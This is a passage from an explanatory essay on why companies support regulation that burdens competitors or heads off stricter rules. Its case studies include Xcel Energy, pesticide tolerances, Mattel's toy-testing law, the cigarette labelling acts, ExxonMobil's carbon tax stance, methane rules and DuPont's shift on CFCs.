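Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, is a better example, though it concerns a state law. In 2004 Colorado's voters approved a renewable energy standard, which required utilities to get a minimum share of their electricity from renewable sources. Xcel had opposed the standard, but soon found that it was a much heavier burden on its biggest competitors, older plants that burned natural gas. These plants could offer cheap electricity because their owners had paid off the construction costs, but they were inefficient, and the standard reversed their advantage. Xcel met its own obligation with little effort and gained market share. It then joined the successful campaign for a stricter standard in 2007.

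Xcel fought the first rule, so it evidently did not set out to use regulation against its competitors. It learned from experience how much the rule benefited it. The low cost of complying might be enough to explain why Xcel stopped objecting, but the gain in market share better explains why it campaigned for more regulation.

### Pesticide makers and their old products

As the Syngenta case suggested, a company can also use regulation against its own off-patent products to stop cheap generic copies of them from competing with its newer products. It gives up only sales that had already become much less profitable.

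*Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (Princeton University, 2019) explains how Princeton political scientist Rebecca Perlman looked for this behaviour. She tracked US tolerances, the legal limits on how much of a pesticide may remain on food, from 1996 to 2015. If regulators changed the limits only because of danger, a product's commercial value should not matter after accounting for its main safety characteristics. Perlman found that commercial interests still explained a significant part of the changes.

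She also found that agrochemical companies systematically petitioned for stricter limits on products that had lost patent protection and for more lenient limits on products that still had it. Farm groups, which also file such petitions, were no more likely to seek stricter limits on off-patent pesticides than on patented ones. If the older products had simply become obsolete or visibly dangerous, one might expect some of their users to seek stricter limits too.

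Companies can influence the limits because regulators depend on them for evidence. A company that wants to restrict its old product can submit damaging studies, but this is embarrassing if it has long told customers that the product was safe. In *Regulating Risk* (2023), Perlman describes a less obvious method, in which the company supports a system where regulators review old products again and treat missing data as a reason to restrict them. It can then let an old product fail the review by declining to pay for new studies. Innovative American companies supported these reviews, while generic manufacturers, who stood to lose from them, opposed them. Winslett (2024), in the review *Rebecca Perlman, Regulating Risk*, compares the innovative companies to Yandle's bootleggers, because consumer advocates and officials wanted stricter standards for other reasons.

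The pattern is weaker in medicine. When a company withdraws a drug, anyone may ask the FDA to determine whether it did so because the drug was unsafe or ineffective. If the FDA finds that it did, generic versions become hard to sell. In about 200 such cases since 2000, Perlman found nine in which the company behaved as she predicted, and in three of these the company got the decision it wanted. The risk to their reputations may discourage companies from using the tactic. They also have less room to shape the evidence, because harm is easier to trace to a drug than to a pesticide.

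Winslett praises the book but says that Perlman should have engaged more directly with rival explanations. One is that older pesticides may really be worse, in ways that a few standard safety measures do not capture. Scientists have also had longer to discover their faults. This could explain why limits on old products tightened, but it explains less well why companies asked for leniency on their patented products at the same time.

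#### Syngenta's 2002 lawsuit

Syngenta's suit against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shows how hard it can be to separate commercial and environmental reasons. The suit concerned metolachlor, a weedkiller that Syngenta's predecessors registered in 1976 and that became the second most widely used herbicide in the United States. The EPA reviewed it in 1995 and found that most uses did not pose an unreasonable risk. The following year the company applied to register a new version, S-metolachlor, which worked as well at about 62.5 percent of the dose.

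According to *Syngenta Crop Protection, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2011 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, the company was unwilling to give up the old version at once because it sold so widely. It proposed to phase in the new one over three to five years. In 1999 it asked the EPA to cancel its registrations for old metolachlor. Cedar Chemical then applied to sell a generic version in January 2000, and two other manufacturers followed. Syngenta petitioned the agency to refuse all three applications, and sued when the petitions seemed about to fail.

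Syngenta was no longer selling the old product itself, so its suit targeted the generic manufacturers' registrations. In a news release, Syngenta (2002) gave an environmental reason. Farmers who used S-metolachlor applied 35 percent less active ingredient, which the company said came to about 20 million pounds less each year. It argued that approving the generics would show that the EPA no longer valued lower-risk products.

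If those figures are right, the environmental benefit was considerable. But Syngenta also made a commercial complaint in court, arguing that the EPA had violated the company's exclusive rights to the studies it had submitted. And although Syngenta had objected to generic metolachlor, it had been willing to keep selling the same chemical for several years while the replacement became established. The EPA approved the generic versions in March and April 2002, then offered to let Syngenta keep its own registration for old metolachlor, which Syngenta declined. The court eventually ruled against Syngenta.

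Syngenta's refusal of that offer fits either reading, since a company would not want to sell the old product if it was concerned about the environment or if it earned more from the new one. The timing of its petitions is better evidence. Syngenta contested each generic application, and the environmental case for S-metolachlor was strongest just when the company most needed protection from cheap copies.

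### Mattel and the 2008 toy safety law

In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toymaker, recalled about two million toys in the United States because their paint contained too much lead, which can damage children's brains. Its suppliers in China had made them. That September the Toy Industry Association, whose members included Mattel, asked the federal government to make safety testing compulsory. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in 2008. The law reduced the amount of lead allowed in children's products and required manufacturers to pay an outside laboratory to test them.

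Mattel lobbied for permission to use its own laboratories. The law allowed this if the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator, found that a company's laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one and had safeguards against pressure from the company. In 2009 the commission approved several of Mattel's laboratories. Other manufacturers could also apply, but few small toymakers had their own laboratories.

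Most small toy makers had to pay for outside tests, and a test costs the same however many toys the company sells. A $1,000 test would add one cent to the cost of each doll in a run of 100,000, but $20 to the cost of each wooden train in a run of 50. Craft producers formed the Handmade Toy Alliance and warned that many of its members would have to close, although the lead scandal had mainly involved mass-produced imports.

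The commission postponed parts of the testing requirement several times, and in August 2011 Congress amended the law. Manufacturers with annual revenue of $1 million or less could now avoid some of the outside testing for any product they made no more than 7,500 of a year. They still had to pay for outside tests for the most serious hazards, including lead in paint. The change came three years after the original law, too late for any manufacturer that had already stopped making toys.

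People who hold the advantage view often cite Mattel, whose own failures helped bring about a law and which obtained an exception that small competitors could not use. The case supports part of their view. Mattel's motive for requesting in-house testing is clear, because it reduced the company's costs. There is much less reason to think that Mattel supported the law to burden craft producers, who took very few of its sales. The House passed the final version by 424 votes to 1, so Congress needed little encouragement from Mattel. Mattel may simply have wanted parents to trust its toys again, and compulsory testing would help with that.

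The law also seems to have done some good. The commission counted 172 toy recalls in the 2008 fiscal year and 34 in 2011. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because they depend on how hard inspectors look, but a fall of that size probably reflects some real improvement. Stricter testing could benefit children even though Congress's original design was needlessly hard on small producers.

### When the public gains as well

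A rule that helps one firm at its competitors' expense may still be worth having. In the example where the rule cost A $5 a unit and B $20, A gained $233 and B lost $642. Buyers lost about $521, counting both the higher price and the purchases they gave up. Together, the firms and their customers lost about $929. The rule would be worth having if it prevented $2,000 of damage to other people, but not if it prevented only $200. A's profit rises by $233 in either case, so A's gain doesn't show whether the rule is worth having.

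When Salop and colleagues first applied the theory to regulation, they also noted that a rule can correct a market failure and enrich some producers at the same time. They thought there was little decisive evidence about which effect usually explains why governments adopt such rules. They proposed using the theory to rule out this motive for a firm's support when the rule could not plausibly have raised both competitors' costs and the firm's profits. If the rule could have done both, someone still has to show that the firm supported it for that reason.

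Carpenter and Moss criticised Stigler on similar grounds, since almost any rule benefits someone. Kennard's study avoids some of this problem because she measured the expected costs separately from the lobbying and compared supporters with firms that took no part. But her result concerns the average firm, so it cannot establish why a particular company, such as Alcoa, took its position.

A cost advantage can also result from responsible behaviour. Suppose a company's managers are worried about the harm their product does and pay for a cleaner process years before anyone requires it. A rule requiring that process would cost the company less than it would cost its competitors. The company would therefore profit from the rule and may well campaign for it, just as it would if its managers had cared only about market share.

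## The view that such firms are heading off something worse

A firm may support a rule that will cost it money and give it no advantage over anyone. On the defence view, it does so because it expects something worse otherwise.

Suppose a firm sees a 40 percent chance that legislators will pass a strict rule costing it $500 million. Its expected loss is 0.4 × 500, or $200 million. A moderate rule would cost it $120 million for certain but would end the campaign for the strict one. The firm backs the moderate rule and is $80 million better off on average.

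The firm breaks even when the chance of the strict rule is 120 / 500, or 24 percent, so we would expect its support only while the chance is higher than that.

| Chance of the strict rule | Most the firm would pay to avoid it | Position on the $120 million rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million | Opposes |
| 24% | $120 million | Indifferent |
| 40% | $200 million | Supports |

In the middle column, where the threat falls to 10 percent, the firm would still accept a rule costing less than $50 million, so it may keep calling for regulation but ask for a much weaker version.

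The example assumes that the moderate rule removes the threat of the strict rule entirely. If it only cut the chance of the strict rule from 40 to 20 percent, it would save the firm $100 million, which is less than the moderate rule costs. Firms with this motive should therefore care a great deal about clauses that prevent further regulation. They may also endorse a proposal that has no chance of passing. The endorsement costs almost nothing, and if it lowers the chance of the strict rule by even five percentage points, it saves the firm $25 million.

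Firms can also head off a strict rule by acting voluntarily. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) base their explanation on the expense of political campaigns for the public. Suppose a chemical plant's neighbours would gain $100,000 from a strict rule but would have to spend $60,000 to win it. They campaign, because they expect to gain $40,000 overall. If the plant first makes changes worth $50,000 to them, the rule would add only another $50,000, which is less than the campaign would cost. The neighbours don't campaign, and are $10,000 better off than if they had campaigned and won. The economists also found that firms released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation increased. They measured the threat by membership of conservation groups, which is imprecise because members can also embarrass a company without legislation.

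### How threats have changed firms' positions

Vormedal and Meckling found much of this pattern in American climate politics. In the 1990s power companies, oil companies and carmakers were largely united against limits on greenhouse gases. By 2007 many chief executives thought federal limits were almost inevitable. California and several north-eastern states were preparing their own, and both main candidates for president in 2008 promised a national law. A 2007 Supreme Court ruling also opened the way for the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases, and in 2009 the agency said it would do so if Congress failed to act.

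Duke Energy and American Electric Power, which relied on coal for nearly 70 and 84 percent of their generation respectively, then backed a national system of tradable permits, provided they received a generous number of permits free. Duke's chief executive, Jim Rogers, had explained the logic in 2005, saying that a company that sees a parade forming can try to block it or "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours".

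The Senate never passed the permit bill. When the Obama administration proposed to limit power plant emissions through the EPA instead, American Electric Power objected that the plan was too much, too soon. This need not have been a change of mind, because the company had supported permits partly to avoid regulation by the EPA and now faced that regulation without the cheap alternative.

General Motors is a better test of the prediction, because the threat it faced rose, fell and rose again within about ten years. In 2011 it joined other carmakers in supporting a federal fuel economy target of 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025. The government had recently bailed it out, and California was planning stricter rules that 13 other states would have followed. Under President Trump, General Motors supported the administration's effort to relax the target, then switched back shortly after he lost the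 2020 election.

Other carmakers' positions depended less on the threat. Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen worked with California to keep the stricter target while Trump was still in office. Vormedal and Meckling attribute this to their larger investments in fuel economy, which had given them an advantage under a strict rule. A firm that first supports a rule to avoid a worse one may later support it because it has become profitable.

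### What a moderate law can buy

A moderate law may be worth much more to a firm than its effect on the odds of a stricter federal one.

Federal regulation can pre-empt state laws. Otherwise, a company that sells nationwide may face different requirements in different states and have to make several versions of its product or meet the strictest standard everywhere. California's plans would have split the American car market in two. DuPont worried similarly about CFC limits that bound only American firms, and AI developers have raised the same concern about state laws. The complaint is often reasonable, since 50 slightly different labels may not protect people any better than one.

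But pre-emption can also remove strict state rules and put little in their place. A federal law may set a minimum, which states may exceed, or a limit on what they may require. Only a limit protects a firm from stricter states, and it also lets the firm concentrate on Congress instead of fighting in every state capital and city council. Glantz and colleagues call pre-emption a key strategy of the tobacco industry because it stops local governments from trying new policies. They give the example of cigarettes designed to be less likely to start fires. The industry blocked a federal standard, but no federal law prevented the states from setting their own, and they did.

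A law can also help a firm in court. A manufacturer that has followed a federal standard can argue that it did what the government considered adequate. American courts usually treat compliance as evidence in the firm's favour, but not as conclusive. The argument is stronger for warnings, because a customer who has seen one on every packet will struggle to claim not to have known the danger.

The third benefit is public standing. In a March 2021 memo, Mike Sommers, the head of the American Petroleum Institute, told the institute's board that reducing flaring, the burning of unwanted gas at wells, was a chance to secure the industry's "license to operate". The House Oversight Committee (2022) published the memo and a presentation in which a public relations firm suggested that BP advocate methane regulation to protect the role of gas and of the company. The memo is good evidence of how Sommers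 justified the policy to the companies that fund the institute. The presentation is weaker evidence because it shows what a consultant recommended, not why BP acted. Democrats investigating the industry chose both documents, and presumably chose damaging ones.

### The cigarette laws of 1965 and 1970

In July 1963 the public relations director of the tobacco company Brown and Williamson told colleagues that the industry was in a "grave crisis". The US Surgeon General was about to report on smoking, and the director feared that the report might severely damage the industry. The report, published in January 1964, concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Calls for restrictions on cigarette marketing followed at every level of government. In June 1964 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, issued a rule requiring health warnings on packets and in advertisements.

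Congress replaced that rule with a weaker one. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required a warning on each packet but not in advertisements, and barred the commission until 1969 from requiring one there. It also prohibited state and local governments from requiring any other health statement. A 1970 law barred states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds.

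Glantz and colleagues regard this pre-emption as a concession that health advocates made to get the warning. They argue that it blocked local efforts to control cigarette advertising for decades, until the 2009 law on FDA authority over tobacco repealed it. By then, they write, American warning labels were the weakest in the world.

They also say that the labels gave the companies an important defence against smokers who sued. The Supreme Court limited that defence in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), when it decided that the 1965 law did not block smokers' claims for damages. The 1970 law did block claims that advertisements after 1969 should have carried clearer warnings, but smokers could still sue for fraud. Companies could also tell a jury that the smoker had read the warning and kept smoking.

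The 1970 law banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio starting in January 1971. By then the companies had two reasons to accept the ban. In 1969 the Federal Communications Commission, which licensed broadcasters, had proposed its own ban. Since 1967 the commission had also applied the Fairness Doctrine to cigarette advertising, requiring broadcasters to cover both sides of the issue. This led to the free anti-smoking messages that Glantz and colleagues believe the industry wanted off the air. In July 1969 the chairman of Philip Morris, speaking for the manufacturers, offered to stop broadcast advertising if Congress protected them from antitrust charges for acting together.

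Federal figures on cigarette consumption are consistent with the anti-smoking messages having worked. Consumption per adult fell every year from 1967 to 1970, then rose slightly in each of the next three as the companies moved their advertising elsewhere. Other things changed over those years, so the figures cannot establish how much the messages contributed. Any ban on broadcast advertising would have ended the broadcasters' obligation to air the messages, no matter who proposed the ban. Congress could have paid for new messages when it passed the ban, and the advocates may have erred by not insisting on this.

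These two laws fit the defence view well. The companies were afraid before the first law passed, a stricter rule already existed, and the law that replaced that rule prevented others. The evidence about the companies' intentions is weaker. The 1963 letter records fear, and Glantz and colleagues infer much of the industry's purpose from how well it did afterwards.

### ExxonMobil and the carbon tax

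In January 2009 Rex Tillerson, then chief executive of ExxonMobil, the largest American oil company, endorsed a carbon tax, which charges businesses for each tonne of carbon they emit. The company had long opposed near-term climate policies. But Barack Obama was about to take office with plans for a system of tradable permits, and Tillerson presented the tax as a better alternative. In 2013, after the permit bill had failed, Tillerson said he would not support introducing a carbon tax at that time. Unearthed's *Inside Exxon's playbook* describes this sequence, which is almost exactly what we would expect if the company had endorsed the tax to head off a policy it liked less.

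Exxon's later conduct fits this view less well. During Trump's first term, when a federal limit on carbon was very unlikely, Exxon, BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips helped found the Climate Leadership Council, a Republican-backed group that proposed a tax of $40 a tonne. Exxon, Shell and BP each gave $1 million to promote it, and ConocoPhillips gave $2 million. Vormedal and Meckling think this support was partly sincere, by which they mean that it matched the companies' commercial interests. Coal produces more than twice as much carbon as natural gas, so the tax would have pushed power companies from coal to gas, which the oil companies also sold. The tax would have added only about 35 cents to a gallon of petrol.

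The council's original plan would also have ended much of the EPA's authority over carbon and protected companies from lawsuits over past emissions, although the council dropped the lawsuit protection in 2019. Exxon could therefore have supported the plan both to gain an advantage and to defend itself.

In May 2021 Keith McCoy, a senior Exxon lobbyist, gave another explanation for the company's support of a carbon tax. He was speaking to an undercover reporter for Unearthed, the investigative arm of Greenpeace UK, who he believed was a recruiter. McCoy said the company knew a carbon tax was not going to happen, but supporting one gave it "a talking point" when members of Congress asked what it supported. He called the policy an effective advocacy tool. Britain's Channel 4 News broadcast the recording on 30 June.

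Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, condemned the remarks and apologised for them, and McCoy said he was deeply embarrassed, according to Offshore Engineer's *Exxon Lobbyist Duped by Greenpeace Says Climate Policy was a Ploy*. A spokesman told Unearthed that McCoy had no part in developing the company's policies and that Exxon was firmly committed to carbon pricing. The spokesman said the company was discussing other ways to price carbon because a tax lacked broad support. Exxon repeated its support for a carbon price that December (S&P Global, 2021).

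McCoy may have exaggerated his own shrewdness to impress a recruiter, and he said part of his explanation came from "the cynical side of me". But he could know how lobbyists used the policy without knowing why the board had adopted it. His account also explains why Exxon's support continued after the threat had passed. Endorsing a tax that Congress won't pass has almost no downside for a company, so it has little reason to stop.

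A better test would be a carbon price that companies had to pay. The United States came closest in 2022, when Congress created a fee on methane that oil and gas companies release above a certain level. *'And Not Much More'*, a September 2026 investigation by Fieldnotes, a group that monitors the industry, reports that trade associations worked with Republicans in Congress to neutralise the fee. In 2025 Congress postponed it for ten years. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its endangerment finding, the scientific declaration behind most federal climate rules, so there is currently very little federal carbon regulation for a carbon tax to head off.

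### Methane rules and low-producing wells

The American Petroleum Institute came to support federal methane regulation in 2021, as the Biden administration was restoring it. Many smaller producers stayed opposed, largely because they own low-producing wells, and checking for leaks costs about the same at a well that produces five barrels a day as at one that produces 1,000. According to EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), about 783,000 of the country's 990,000 oil and gas wells are "marginal", or low-producing. These wells account for only about 7 percent of output but around half of the methane from wells, according to *Trump EPA Proposal Guts Methane Pollution Rule* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group.

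The Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry looks for administration, Congress to cement pro-fossil fuel agenda* reports that the head of the Independent Petroleum Association of America, which represents smaller producers, said changing the methane rules matters particularly to them. Some large companies also own old wells. Hilcorp, a big private company known for buying them, faced steep costs under the rule that the Biden administration completed in 2024. ProPublica reports that Hilcorp's owner, who had never been a leading political donor, gave millions to Trump's campaign that year.

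Public standing is a more likely motive for the large companies' support of the rule than a wish to ruin the small ones. Oil sells at a world price, and closing wells that supply 7 percent of American output would do little to raise it. Chemnick (2026), in *The awkward exception in EPA's climate repeal*, notes that industry groups cite federal rules to prove their environmental credentials to investors and to importing countries that care about the climate.

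The large companies supported regulation without necessarily accepting the 2024 rule as written. That May, the American Petroleum Institute and another producers' association petitioned the EPA to reconsider it, according to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (Harvard EELP, 2026). Some of their complaints evidently had merit, since the Biden administration agreed to review two parts of the rule.

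After Trump returned to office in 2025, the EPA began to weaken the whole rule. It postponed many deadlines by 18 months. In April 2026 it relaxed the two disputed parts by more than it had first proposed. On 27 October 2026 it proposed much larger changes, including separate standards for certain types of well, perhaps marginal ones, and an end to the programme under which outside monitors report very large leaks. The proposal would also let companies burn off oil-well gas that the 2024 rule would have made them sell. These October changes are not final, because the public must first have at least 48 days to comment.

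On the day the EPA repealed the endangerment finding, an American Petroleum Institute official said the institute still supported "smart, effective federal regulation", including of methane. Chemnick reports that this support was one reason the administration decided to keep a methane rule at all.

The defence view may still explain this support, although it seems to predict that support would vanish with the threat. A firm in the example would pay up to $50 million even when the chance of a strict rule was only 10 percent, and a weak methane rule might cost the companies less than that while satisfying investors and foreign customers. Fieldnotes found that companies and trade groups discussed methane with the EPA at least 38 times in the administration's first year. It also quotes notes from a private 2017 meeting of executives, which describe starting with voluntary measures until "that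 (and not much more) becomes the regulation".

Fieldnotes is a critic of the industry, and several of the organisations it approached disputed its description of their aims. But other records support its account. The National Security Archive (2026), a group that obtains government documents, found that oil and gas companies publicly urged the EPA to keep its greenhouse gas reporting system while the industry privately pushed to weaken the part that would have revealed more methane. The large companies appear to have wanted a federal methane rule throughout, but a less demanding one than Biden's.

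### When a compromise is the best law available

People who work with such companies can accept that the firms are trying to head off something worse and still defend the resulting compromise. A firm that supports a rule out of fear of something worse is responding to voters, campaigners and courts, which is how public pressure is supposed to work. If the firm's support also gets the bill through, the compromise may be the strongest law anyone could have passed.

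A moderate rule can benefit both the firm and the campaigners. Suppose the strict rule in the first example would prevent 1,000 deaths and the moderate one 500. Campaigners who hold out for the strict rule have a 40 percent chance of success, so they would prevent 400 deaths on average. If they accept the moderate rule, they prevent 500 and the firm saves $80 million.

If the moderate rule would prevent only 300 deaths, the campaigners should hold out, unless accepting it leaves the strict rule possible later. With a 20 percent chance of still winning the strict rule and preventing the other 700 deaths, the compromise would prevent an expected 300 + 0.2 × 700, or 440, deaths, which is better than holding out. A clause that forbids stricter rules reduces that to 300, so campaigners can lose more through pre-emption than through a weak standard.

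A moderate law that leaves room for further regulation may also change what firms want. After Germany required catalytic converters in the 1980s, its carmakers lobbied for a European standard so that foreign competitors would bear the cost too. American insurers and employers defended the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, in the Supreme Court, largely because they had already invested in complying with it. Vormedal and Meckling see reform as a series of such laws, each of which can create supporters for the next.

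The 1965 cigarette law is a poor example of the best available compromise, because it replaced a stricter rule that a federal agency had already issued, though the companies might have defeated that rule in court. Glantz and colleagues cite smoking bans on aircraft as proof that health groups could win without the industry. Congress banned smoking on short flights in 1988, on most domestic flights in 1989 and on all flights to and from the United States in 2000, despite vehement opposition from tobacco companies. But a ban on smoking for a few hours threatened cigarette sales much less than limits on advertising did, and the industry might have fought harder against a greater threat.

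Even a good compromise may not outlast the pressure that produced it, so its supporters have reason to make it hard to undo. In 2021 Congress overturned the first Trump administration's repeal of methane limits, using a procedure that bars an agency from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation. Lawyers told Chemnick that this prevents the EPA from abolishing methane regulation for oil and gas entirely, even if the companies want it to. The agency has still proposed making the rule much weaker.

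## DuPont and the phase-out of CFCs

DuPont fought limits on CFCs for most of the decade after scientists first linked them to ozone loss. It supported an international limit in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making the chemicals. The company says it followed the science throughout. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont pursued its economic interests, under pressure from the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. The two accounts agree on most of the events, so choosing between them depends largely on what DuPont knew, and what it stood to gain, on particular dates.

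### What CFCs were for and how they destroy ozone

Early refrigerators used coolants such as ammonia, which is poisonous. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and two colleagues at General Motors identified CFCs as a safer replacement. CFCs do not burn, have no smell and are barely toxic. General Motors patented them and developed the manufacturing process with DuPont, which sold them as Freon.

Manufacturers spent the next four decades promoting other uses for CFCs, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). CFCs pushed hairspray and deodorant out of cans, made the bubbles in plastic foam and cleaned electronic circuits. By 1974 cosmetic and household sprays accounted for about half of the world's emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage each chemical does.

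The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also lets them survive long enough to reach the ozone layer, high in the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light at that height is strong enough to break a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule. The chlorine (Cl) then reacts with ozone (O3) and with loose oxygen atoms (O):

Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

The two reactions turn an ozone molecule and a single oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen (O2) and leave the chlorine atom free to react again. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way.

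Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica in spring, and this seasonal thinning of the layer is called the "ozone hole". The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the ozone treaties, explains that a ring of strong winds traps very cold air there, where clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine into more active forms, which destroy ozone quickly once sunlight returns.

### The pledge and the ban on spray cans

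In 1972, before anyone had connected CFCs with ozone, DuPont invited other manufacturers to discuss what happened to the gases after their release. Nineteen companies formed a research panel, which eventually gave at least $20 million to university and government laboratories. This is some of the better evidence that DuPont acted responsibly, because it faced no ozone regulation at the time.

Two years later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. They warned that a 10 percent loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and they called for a ban on CFC sprays. DuPont then had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

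In 1975 DuPont pledged to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed that they posed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better evidence, and warned that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans. Andersen and colleagues describe worse behavior by others in the industry, including personal attacks and blacklisting, and report that one trade magazine suggested Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents.

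Consumers and their suppliers moved faster than the government. In 1975 the household products company SC Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed. This put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and in 1978 federal agencies banned all non-essential ones. Canada and Sweden acted too, but most of Europe did not.

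The ban left American producers with more factories than they needed and unable to raise prices, which stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and the other American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the global market, while Britain's ICI and France's Atochem kept selling CFCs for sprays. Having seen the effects of its own government acting alone, DuPont had a commercial reason to want any further limits to bind European producers as well.

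DuPont supported some regulation in these years, though it resisted rules aimed at particular DuPont products. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who took charge of the company in 1974, thought that fighting every environmental bill did the industry more harm than good. He had a senior executive help Congress and the EPA draft the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which required companies to test new chemicals. In 1980 DuPont broke with its trade association to support a law that made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites.

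### Why DuPont stopped looking for substitutes

DuPont spent about $70 million researching CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It found several candidates, but some were toxic, and the others cost more than CFCs, so customers would not switch while CFCs were available. Around 1980, DuPont stopped funding the programme.

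DuPont's situation closely resembled the two-firm example, in which neither firm can sell the safer version until a law takes the cheaper one off the market. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Closing DuPont's own CFC plants would not have solved the problem, because American competitors had spare capacity and could have supplied many of its customers.

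In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the controls on CFCs in sprays to other uses and eventually banning CFCs. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of producers and users, to resist the proposal. If DuPont had wanted to switch away from CFCs but could not do so alone, it should have welcomed the proposal.

DuPont's defence is that the danger seemed to be shrinking. A 1981 industry assessment published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, reported that new chemical data had reduced the predicted long-term ozone loss from about 10 percent to about 6 percent within a year. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its own estimate to between 2 and 4 percent soon afterwards. The Reagan administration also had little interest in new limits. The lower estimates gave DuPont a reason to think the matter less urgent, but they had changed so much in a few years that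 they could change again. If they did, the company would have less to offer because the research had stopped.

### The ozone hole and the change of position in 1986

In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply every spring since at least 1981. Existing models had predicted a slow decline over many decades, and none could explain a hole. Scientists disagreed about whether CFCs or natural processes were responsible.

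CFC use was also growing again, as sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost sales to spray makers. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began to study the effects of this growth. They found that it would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tried, and DuPont's internal assessment was that the world should hold production at its existing level. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the director of the Alliance believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted.

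In September 1986, the Alliance announced its support for an international limit. DuPont followed with a statement, dated 26 September, backing a protocol to limit worldwide emissions under an existing UN convention on ozone. The company saw no immediate danger from current emissions, but said that scientists could not yet specify a safe rate of growth. It estimated that substitutes could be available in volume in about five years if the "necessary incentives" existed, and said that neither the market nor regulation had provided them.

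In the statement, DuPont gave a scientific reason for changing its position. It said it had previously thought it safe to wait, partly because total production was not growing. Production had now returned to its mid-1970s level. The argument is reasonable, and the timing fits it.

DuPont asked for much less than the EPA wanted. A cap on growth would have let the company keep selling as much as it already did. Its officials preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA and environmental groups wanted one of about ten.

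In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required CFC production to fall by about half by the end of the century. Maxwell and Briscoe say DuPont officials favoured this compromise over American rules that would have demanded a faster phase-out. DuPont also wanted, and got, assurances from American negotiators that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage. The defence view explains DuPont's conduct well up to this point.

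### What DuPont stood to gain

CFCs had become a poor business. DuPont had to give large customers big discounts on CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types. Falkner notes that CFCs brought in only 2 percent of the company's revenue in 1987, at below-average profit margins.

The substitutes looked much more profitable than CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the industry expected to sell them at five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. The substitutes were harder to make and required plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so fewer companies could compete. The leading producers also planned to specialise in different compounds, which would limit competition further.

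Because the substitutes also cost more to make, their higher price did not guarantee a higher profit. In 1987 experts working for the EPA estimated that the substitutes would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Suppose that a kilogram of CFC sold for $1.50 and cost $1.40 to make, while a kilogram of substitute sold for $10 and cost $7. A producer would earn $10 on 100 kilograms of CFC and $30 on 10 kilograms of substitute. It would have to pay for its new plants out of that margin, but it could still make more money after losing most of its sales volume.

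Customers had little reason to fight the price increase. If a refrigerator held 200 grams of coolant at $1.50 a kilogram, the coolant cost 30 cents. A tenfold rise would add $2.70 to the price of an appliance worth hundreds of dollars. Customers worried more about having to replace equipment early, and a gradual transition would avoid that.

Customers would not pay five times as much for a new coolant while the old one was on sale, so only government regulation could create a market for substitutes. DuPont's largest competitors could make substitutes too, so its advantage did not come mainly from hurting them. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the big producers as joint winners and small producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers. Kennard's profit condition compares a firm's costs with its competitors', so it leaves out what DuPont could gain by selling customers a more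 expensive product.

#### The story about patents

A popular commercial explanation for DuPont's turn against CFCs is that its patents were about to expire. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry did not influence the decision.

General Motors patented the basic CFCs around 1930, and American patents then lasted 17 years, so those patents would have run out by about 1950, decades before the phase-out. Andersen and colleagues trace the claim that chemical companies invented the ozone problem to sell substitutes to people who rejected the science altogether. That claim is hard to reconcile with the companies' long campaign against the ozone theory. The pesticide cases show that firms do sometimes use regulation against their own off-patent products. But DuPont had been selling CFCs as an ordinary commodity for decades, and what changed in the 1980s was the prospect of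 regulation.

### Three weeks in March 1988

The evidence against CFCs became much stronger soon after the Montreal Protocol. In autumn 1987, research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found high levels of chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above). A scientific conference in November confirmed that chlorine chemicals were the main cause of the hole, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's chronology, *Additional Dates of Interest*.

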